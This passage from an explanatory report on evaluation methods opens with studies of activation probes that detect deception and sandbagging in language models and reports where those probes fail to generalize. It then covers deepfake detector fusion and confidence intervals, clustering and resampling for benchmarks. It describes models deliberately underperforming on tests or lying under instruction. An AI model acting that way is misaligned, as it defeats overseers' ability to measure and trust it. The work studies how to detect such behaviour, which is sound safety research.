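Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Because there are thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many probes can separate the training data equally well. Some of them will rely on features that correlate with deception only in that dataset.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset of role-play scenarios and tested it on three others. The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, but only 0.606 on a dataset of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, so the probe would be of little use for detecting sandbagging. Because two of the test datasets concern insider trading, the study covers only two new kinds of deception.

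A probe trained on that dataset reached 0.869 in 5-fold cross-validation, so the activations did contain information about sandbagging. To find out which information transfers, Yoo and Skapars computed 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most. They then trained probes on selected components, still using only role-play examples to set the weights.

| Probe | What it used from the test dataset | Insider trading (the harder set) | Sandbagging |
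|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components picked by a language model | Nothing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components picked by test-set performance | Labels, to pick components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | Labels, to set the weights | about 0.94 | 0.869 |

For the second row, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and rated how likely the contrast was to carry over to other settings. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

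Only the first two rows estimate performance on a new dataset. The third shows that a probe that transfers well exists, but finding it required labels from the target dataset, so its score is an upper bound, as the authors say. The test datasets may also have influenced the first two rows, because the authors chose which layer to probe based on its scores across datasets in earlier work, which may have included the same test datasets. The results also come from only one model and one training dataset.

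### One universal probe or a probe for each type?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. They gave Gemma 2 9B each statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some varying the general wording and others targeting one type of deception, such as evasion or concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

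| Probe | How the test datasets influenced the choice | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions from earlier work | Not used to choose the instructions | 0.689 on average |
| One universal probe | Best on 150 examples from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 on average |
| Probe matched to each dataset | Best on the test dataset itself | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on each dataset | Trained on 80% of it, tested on the other 20% | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

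The last row shows how misleading a random split can be, since a developer who tested only within datasets would conclude that detecting deception was almost solved. On one dataset about lying under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been reacting to honesty in a role that called for a lie.

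The universal probe's gain of 0.032 doesn't cleanly measure how well it works on new datasets, because the average includes the three datasets used to choose the probe. The researchers excluded only the 150 selection examples from testing. Choosing the probe on nine datasets and testing it on the tenth, with each dataset held out in turn, would have avoided this overlap.

The gain of 0.108 from matching is harder to interpret because the probes were chosen on the test data, so some of the gain is luck. The paper calls this result a post-hoc oracle and checks its stability by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 deception-specific probes on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But both halves come from the same dataset, and a rank doesn't show how much of the 0.108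 would remain if the probes were chosen on separate data.

Sandbagging was hard to detect here too. The default probe had an AUC of 0.518, and the best matched probe had 0.657. Yet Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe with the default instructions scored above 0.96 on datasets including sandbagging. Success on one language model evidently doesn't guarantee success on another, so evaluators may need to hold out language models too.

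### A gain that shrank as the held-out unit grew

Detectors of faked videos provide the clearest measurement of how the held-out unit affects a conclusion. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and Nguyen, 2026) uses 22 datasets to compare ways of combining four existing detectors. The simple way is a weighted average of the four scores. *Feature fusion* instead trains a classifier on all the detectors' internal features, and *routing* gives the detectors different weights for each video.

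They varied which videos the combining method could learn from but always scored the results the same way. The first two columns of figures show differences in AUC, where one point is 0.01. The last column shows how many more fakes the weighted average caught than the best single detector, in percentage points, when 1% of real videos are wrongly flagged as fake.

| Held out from training | Feature fusion minus weighted average | Routing minus plain average | Extra fakes caught by the weighted average |
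|---|---|---|---|
| Random videos | +3.71 | +0.36 | +15.8 |
| Whole datasets | +1.19 | +0.16 | +21.4 |
| Whole families | +0.28 | −0.07 | +21.2 |

The gain from feature fusion was statistically significant in all three repetitions with random or dataset folds, and in none with family folds. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removed most of the inflation but was still misleading, because sibling datasets shared people and real videos. Holding out a large family also leaves less training data, which could explain part of the fall, since it may hurt feature fusion more than a weighted average.

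Feature fusion may still help despite the final 0.28, because with only 12 families the test could reliably detect only gains of roughly two points or more. The evidence against routing is stronger, since the results rule out a difference of more than half a point from the plain average.

The last column shows that a real gain can persist under a stricter split. However, this measure depends only on how the test videos rank, so the 1% false-alarm threshold is set using the test data. Combining detectors improves the ranking, but a threshold fixed in advance might not produce 1% false alarms on a new family.

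Collins and colleagues chose the four detectors in advance and fitted each combining method without the held-out videos. They changed the families because an audit found that 48 of the 178 real videos in one dataset also appeared in another that they had treated as unrelated. Under the old grouping, one repetition had shown a significant gain of 0.96 points for feature fusion. Changing groups after seeing results can be a way of tuning them, but the conclusion held under both broader and narrower definitions of a family. All four detectors had trained on one of the 12 families, and leaving it out of the evaluation did not change the conclusions.

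### Four attempts at every task

CatchBench also tests whether a detector can tell failed agent runs from successful ones. It uses 660 runs from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in which four models each attempted the same 165 tasks once. The main detection tests split the data by run. With five random folds, about 99% of test runs have at least one other attempt at the same task in the training data.

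Zhao and colleagues do account for the grouping when they calculate intervals. They repeatedly resample whole tasks, keeping all four attempts together. A detector that uses run length and the links between steps has an AUC of 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.72. The resampling corrects the false precision but doesn't change the training and test data, so Zhao and colleagues warn that the intervals "do not establish performance on unseen tasks, models, or domains".

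An evaluator could test the detector on new tasks by holding out 33 tasks at a time, with all their attempts. Holding out one model's 165 runs would test it on a new model, and training on the 460 retail runs and testing on the 200 airline runs would test it on a new domain. Only a split by task would show whether the score is much lower on new tasks. It might not be, because the detector uses only counts and summaries of a run's structure, which may not identify the task.

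Differences between datasets are a more visible problem. In SWE-Gym, a collection of programming runs, failed runs tend to be shorter, and a flexible model using only run size reached an AUC of 0.82. The same kind of model reached only 0.63 on tau-bench. On SWE-Gym, adding the links between steps appeared to raise the AUC by 0.147 over a model that assumed a linear effect of run size, but the gain disappeared (−0.005) against a model that allowed a curved effect. The authors chose the second comparison after seeing the first result, so they label it exploratory.

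### When is a narrow detector enough?

A detector that works in only one setting can still be useful. If a company wants to catch one known kind of deception by one model in one application, the relevant test is one within that setting. The AUCs above 0.99 suggest that a probe trained on matching data can do very well there. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, then train and test probes for those kinds.

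Their best evidence that matching works in advance comes from 16 new datasets, each built around one type of deception. They matched probes to datasets by type, so test scores did not affect the choice. The matched probe beat the default one on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three of the 16 probes on eight, compared with three expected by chance. This is moderate support for matching. The model was also instructed to deceive in the new datasets, much as in the training data, so they are an easier test than deception without such instructions.

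Using several narrow detectors to cover different threats increases false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 1% of honest responses would together flag almost 5% if their errors were independent. Each detector also needs its own test. If the company replaces the language model, it will have to train and test every probe again, because the old probes' weights apply to the old model's activations.

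## How much evidence does a small set of test questions hold?

A score comes from a limited number of test questions, however carefully an evaluator separates training and test data. To isolate that problem, suppose the model is already trained and has never seen the questions. There are no folds, so there is no overlap between training sets, which makes cross-validation intervals too narrow. Even so, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, often makes the score look more precise than it is.

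### When the usual interval fails

If a model answers 10 of 10 questions correctly, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all ten right 11% of the time, so the result does not rule out that accuracy. Three other methods avoid this problem.

The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval contains every accuracy that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. For 10 out of 10, its lower end is the accuracy θ at which ten correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving $\theta^{10}=0.025$ gives 69%, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. For k correct answers out of n, the ends are

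$$\theta_{\text{low}}=B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1),\qquad \theta_{\text{high}}=B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k),$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has a share q of its probability. (The lower end is 0 if k = 0, and the upper end is 1 if k = n.)

The *Wilson* interval still uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score. With z = 1.96, this gives

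$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}} .$$

A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the accuracy before the test. If the prior makes all accuracies from 0 to 100% equally probable, the distribution after the test is

$$\theta \mid k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k),$$

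and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Correct answers | Usual | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova compared these methods on simulated benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should, and so did *bootstrap* intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close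 to 95% at every size, while the exact ones were wider than necessary.

Much of the failure comes from perfect and zero scores, for which the usual interval has zero width. If all true accuracies are equally probable, so are all scores from 0 to n. With ten questions, 2 of the 11 possible scores are perfect or zero, so coverage cannot exceed 82%. With 100 questions, only 2 of 101 are, which explains most of the 2.5-point shortfall in coverage. The usual interval therefore works fairly well for a score of 80 out of 100 but poorly for a very strong model. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will get all 100 questions right 13% of the time. A later section applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which no failure occurs.

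The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The Wilson interval needs no prior and is a good default for a single score. The Bayesian method is more useful for measures that are not simple averages, such as F1, because the evaluator can draw many plausible sets of error rates and calculate F1 for each.

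### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 72. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the 8-point lead would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, or 6.0 points, and the interval would be 8 ± 11.8. But both models answered the same questions, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting B's score from A's on each question and finding the standard error of the average difference. The result is the same as

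$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Pairing narrows the interval when r is positive, meaning that the models tend to find the same questions hard. The table shows two invented sets of results with the same totals.

| | Models fail on similar questions | Failures are almost unrelated |
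|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 58 |
| Only A right | 10 | 22 |
| Only B right | 2 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Correlation r | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Paired 95% interval | 8 ± 6.6 | 8 ± 11.7 |

With few questions, an exact version of *McNemar's test* is safer than the normal approximation. The test uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. The middle column has 12 of these, and A wins ten. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 22 to 14 would occur about 24% of the time.

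The gain from pairing can be modest on real questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Pairing lowered the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly with or without pairing.

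Only three of those five differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result. In simulations of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one apparently significant difference among the six pairs 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A ranking can be uncertain even on a large benchmark. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction. Only total scores were available, so the analysis could not pair the models' answers to each question. Pairing might have made some of those three gaps significant.

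### What related questions are worth

All of these intervals treat the questions as independent. Suppose instead that a benchmark has g groups of m questions, so n = gm, and that only results from different groups are independent. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two results from the same group.

The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ². Each result also has m − 1 partners in its group, which gives n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Therefore

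$$\mathrm{var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}<\frac{g}{\rho}\qquad\text{for }0<\rho<1 .$$

In the running example of 20 patients with ten recordings each, ρ = 0.3 would give a design effect of 3.7, so the 200 results would hold as much evidence as about 54 independent results. More recordings of the same patients could never raise this number above 20/0.3, or about 67.

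The value of ρ depends on the model's results, so it can differ between two models on the same benchmark. If a model's accuracy is about the same on every passage, ρ will be near zero even though the questions are grouped by passage.

Miller gives a *clustered standard error* that doesn't require groups of equal size or a separate estimate of ρ. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question i in group c and SE is the usual standard error, then

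$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)} .$$

When results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in ten languages. The effective sample sizes follow from the ratios of the standard errors.

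| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of its effective sample size.

Anthropic recommends deciding what counts as a group by asking what the benchmark's builders drew at random, such as a passage. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* that when people rate a model's answers, the group may be the user, because one person's questions and ratings may resemble each other.

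### Why the clustered formula fails with few groups

Suppose a benchmark has four passages with five questions each, and a model gets 5, 5, 4 and 2 of them right, or 80% overall. For each passage, the formula adds up the questions' deviations from the overall average. It then squares these totals, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. The average is four correct answers per passage, so the totals are 1, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 6, and with n = 20 questions, the standard error is √6/20, or 12.2 points.

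If the model had instead got four questions right on every passage, all the totals would be zero, and so would the standard error. With only four passages, this can easily happen by chance. With a single passage, the formula always gives zero, because deviations from the average add up to zero.

For g equal groups, the estimated variance is on average only (g − 1)/g of the true variance. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the estimate comes from only g totals. The evaluator can multiply the variance by g/(g − 1) and take the multiplier from a t-distribution with g − 1 degrees of freedom. For the scores of 5, 5, 4 and 2, this widens the margin from ±24 to ±45 points, which reflects how little evidence four passages provide. These corrections do not help when the four totals are equal, because the estimated variance is then zero.

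Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions too, and the clustered intervals still had too little coverage on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model with group effects came close to the intended rate. In this model, each group t has its own accuracy, scattered around the overall accuracy θ:

$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\bigr),\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{d+1}.$$

The number of correct answers in the group then follows a binomial distribution with accuracy $\theta_t$. The method draws many pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by how well it fits the results, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

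With few groups, the prior for d matters a great deal. Bowyer and colleagues use an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which gives ρ a 63% chance of being above 0.5 and almost no chance of being below 0.1. They also generated their test data from this prior, so the good coverage may not carry over to benchmarks with weak grouping. An evaluator who expects a small ρ should choose a broader prior.

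### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision an evaluation loses when it draws its problems from fewer sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted each problem 64 times. Each simulated evaluation drew 100 problems, with a fixed mix of difficulty levels, and used 16 attempts at each. Qiu repeated the draw 1,000 times for each design.

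| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though the scores varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100. A 10-point gap between two models tested on different sets of ten templates could therefore be noise.

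The intraclass correlation, ρ, explains most of this. Its median estimate in the pilot data was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Generating 1,000 problems from the same ten templates would raise that number only to 13.5.

A design effect of 7.66 should multiply the standard deviation by √7.66, or 2.8, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The difference comes from drawing templates without replacement from a limited pool. If an evaluation uses every template in the pool, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty about the pool's average. For g of G groups and m of M problems in each, with a single difficulty level, the variance is

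$$\mathrm{var}(\bar s)=\Bigl(1-\frac{g}{G}\Bigr)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{g}+\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{M}\Bigr)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{gm}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{gm}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between groups, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between problems within a group, and $\sigma_a^2$ the noise from the model's varying attempts. The factors 1 − g/G and 1 − m/M are *finite-population corrections*.

To check predictions, Qiu estimated the variances from a pilot and measured the actual spread on other templates. The design with 100 templates used 40 of the 85 templates available there at the easiest level and 30 of the 40 at the hardest, which made its scores unusually stable and increased the ratio. With the corrections, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

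The correction is right for a claim about the benchmark's own pool of templates. For a claim about templates that nobody has written yet, the pool is effectively unlimited, so the factor 1 − g/G should be left at 1. The figure of 13 independent problems applies to this second kind of claim.

### Grouping in software tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu analysed 129 publicly submitted systems and found much weaker grouping. Estimates of ρ from ten randomly chosen submissions had a median of 0.037. If an evaluation draws 40 tasks from two repositories, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.037 = 1.7, so the tasks provide about as much evidence as 23 independent ones. By comparison, 100 mathematics problems from ten templates provided only as much evidence as 13 independent ones.

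The table compares 40 tasks from a few repositories with 40 drawn at random from all 500. The ratios are medians.

| Repositories × tasks | Predicted ratio of standard deviations | Measured ratio | Coverage when resampling whole repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0% |

Scores from eight repositories varied slightly less than scores from randomly drawn tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them covers most of the variety. A random draw of tasks may take too many from one repository. Leaving out the finite-population corrections made the predictions 25% to 35% too high.

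Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark, because it gives small repositories as much weight as large ones. Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the 12 repositories, the design effect for a claim about *new* repositories would be about 2.5, so the benchmark would provide about as much evidence as 200 independent tasks. Uneven repository sizes would reduce that number further.

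### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

A test set with one or two groups cannot show how much groups differ, but other data can. Qiu multiplied the width of the usual interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, taking ρ from the pilot or from earlier submissions. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with grouped problems, and to about 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. The multiplier omits the finite-population corrections because the usual standard error also omits them.

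Results from three earlier SWE-bench submissions predicted the typical loss of precision almost as well as results from ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of submissions, so a team should recalculate ρ once it has its own results. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot needed about 15 source questions to be reliable. It took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems, so a pilot is worth running only if a team will use the estimate many times.

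The method failed for *pass@16*, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The widened intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Each set of 16 attempts yields one outcome per problem, solved or not, so the pilot contained little information about differences between templates. Its estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61. The formula for widening the interval may also omit something that matters more for pass@16, and Qiu could not separate the two explanations.

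The first version of the analysis itself had a leak between the pilot and test data. GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty levels all derive from the same 100 source questions. Qiu had split the templates separately within each level, so an easy version of a question could be in the pilot and a harder version in the test data. The pilot contained about 35 source questions, and between 28 and 37 source questions appeared in both the pilot and the test data. Splitting by source question instead left the results for single attempts almost unchanged. For pass@16, the median ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Some of that fall may be because the new pilot had only 15 distinct questions.

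A design effect can also fit the data well when questions don't share a source. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems without templates. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups, and the formula predicted the increase in spread fairly well (3.1 times, against a measured 2.9). But the increase came from the changing mix of easy and hard problems. When every draw had the same mix, the usual interval had 99% coverage. An evaluator should therefore fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels before estimating ρ for shared sources.

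### More attempts or more tasks?

AI agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. These attempts form a group too. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variation. Suppose an evaluator draws g tasks at random and runs K attempts at each. Let $p_i$ be the agent's probability of success on task i, τ² the variance of $p_i$ between tasks, and $\sigma_a^2$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single attempt. If attempts at the same task are independent, which a later section questions, then

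$$\mathrm{var}(\bar s)=\frac{\tau^2}{g}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{gK}.$$

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and $\sigma_a^2$ is 1/6. The table gives the standard errors for 20 tasks, in percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Total attempts | For new tasks of the same kind | For these 20 tasks only | Treating all attempts as separate tasks |
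|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Going from 20 attempts per task to 100 takes 1,600 more runs and reduces the standard error for new tasks by 0.3 points. With only 20 tasks, more attempts can't reduce it below √(τ²/20), or 6.5 points. The design effect gives the same limit. Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + $\sigma_a^2$), which is 1/3, so repeated attempts at 20 tasks provide at most as much information as one attempt at each of 60 independent tasks. Using 400 runs on 400 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 for 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks.

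Milletarì and Kundu simulated one such set of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points. The smaller figure is close to the correct standard error if the evaluator only wants the agent's success rate on these 20 tasks. In that case, the term τ²/g disappears and more attempts can make the estimate as precise as desired.

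If new tasks cost no more than new attempts, one attempt per task gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of runs. Often a task takes expert time to write. If writing one costs as much as c attempts, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\tau^2}} .$$

With c = 50 and the variances above, ten attempts per task is best. When tasks come from templates, a third term for the templates limits how much adding attempts or tasks can reduce the variance. On GSM-Symbolic, doubling the variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

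Lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are, can remove the noise between attempts. Miller advises against this because it changes the model under test and can make the score less precise. Suppose the probabilities of a correct answer to true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts cannot reduce it. If an answer is a single token, the evaluator can instead remove the noise without changing the model by scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

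Measures that combine several attempts need the same care. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5), but only a 3% chance of five successes (pass^5). The evaluator should calculate such a measure for each task and then average over tasks. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average pass@5 is 50%. Applying the formula to the overall success rate of 50% would wrongly give 97%. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on about 500 business tasks, the trained version had a clearly higher success rate on single attempts, but its lead on pass@5 was not significant.

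Extra attempts are more valuable for comparing two models on the same tasks, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks but none of the noise between attempts. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of δ in 80% of tests, with a 5% false-positive rate:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma_a^2/K}{\delta^2}.$$

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and both models have the same noise. If each model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, ω² is 1/12. (Miller's example uses 1/9, which doesn't follow from these assumptions.) Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 3,600 questions with one attempt each, or about 1,000 with ten attempts each. Even with unlimited attempts, it takes about 730 questions.

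## What if results depend on earlier results?

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that one attempt has no effect on the next. An agent that keeps notes between tasks breaks this assumption, because a mistake in its notes can spoil every later task. People can also make later results depend on earlier ones. An evaluator may look at the scores so far before deciding whether to continue, and a developer may use each score to improve the model and then retest it on the same questions.

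### When one result resembles the last

In the simplest model of a sequence, neighbouring results have a correlation of φ, results two steps apart have φ², and so on. This is called *first-order autocorrelation*. Adding up the covariances, as for the design effect, gives

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{n}\Bigr)\varphi^k\Bigr]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi},$$

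so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}.$$

With n = 300 and φ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 × 0.5/1.5 = 100. For an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from ±4.5 to ±7.8 percentage points. With φ = 0.9, the effective sample size would be only about 16.

Other patterns of correlation need their own sum. In the earlier example with ten-day labels, labels d days apart have a correlation of (10 − d)/10. If the model's errors are correlated in the same way, the term in square brackets is 1 + 2(0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 10, and a 200-day test block gives about as much information as 20 independent days.

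Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, simulated a sequence of 360 values in which only values within ten steps of each other were dependent. In 20,000 repetitions, the average differed from its expected value by 0.10 or more 6.8% of the time. For independent values, a standard inequality shows that this probability is at most 0.15%, so a difference that large was at least 45 times as likely with the dependent values.

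### Resampling blocks and whole tasks

The *block bootstrap* gives an interval for the average without requiring a formula for the correlation. The evaluator cuts the sequence into overlapping blocks of b neighbouring results, draws blocks at random with replacement until there are n results again, and calculates their average. After repeating the draw thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Each block preserves the dependence between the results inside it.

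The estimated standard error depends on the block length. With n = 300, φ = 0.5 and 80% accuracy, the correct standard error is 4.0 points. Resampling single results gives about 2.3 points, and resampling blocks of 20 gives about 3.7. Blocks of 100 give only about 3, because 300 results contain just three separate blocks of that length.

A conclusion can depend on the block length, b. Opoku and Banahene compared their forecasting method with an established one and found no significant advantage on real data with their main block length. With blocks of 720 hours, their method had a significant advantage in two comparisons. They also tried blocks of 2,160 hours, but a resample of the electricity data then held only five blocks, and they treat those results as a sensitivity check.

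When a sequence breaks naturally into separate tasks, the evaluator can resample whole tasks instead. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis tasks with 2,225 turns in total. Each turn is a new request, and the agent's code and variables carry over between turns. A wrong table in turn 2 can therefore spoil the answer in turn 20, even if the agent makes no mistakes in that turn. Such cascading errors were the largest category of failures caused by the length of the tasks, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenths of a task.

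The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, averaged 48.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.8% to 55.0% when Xu and colleagues resampled whole tasks. Treating all 2,225 turns as independent would have given a margin of about ±2 points instead of ±7. The wider interval is about what 220 independent turns would give, or roughly three per task.

Even this may be too optimistic, because some tasks share a dataset. For example, four of the 12 business tasks analyse the same Netflix data. Resampling by dataset would be safer when making claims about new datasets.

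Resampling is also unreliable with very few tasks. The sports category has only three, and GPT-5.4's interval there runs from 4.8% to 14.3%. A resample of three tasks has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the lowest-scoring one. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest task score to the highest. The range of three random draws contains the population median only 75% of the time.

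### Should the evaluator reset the system?

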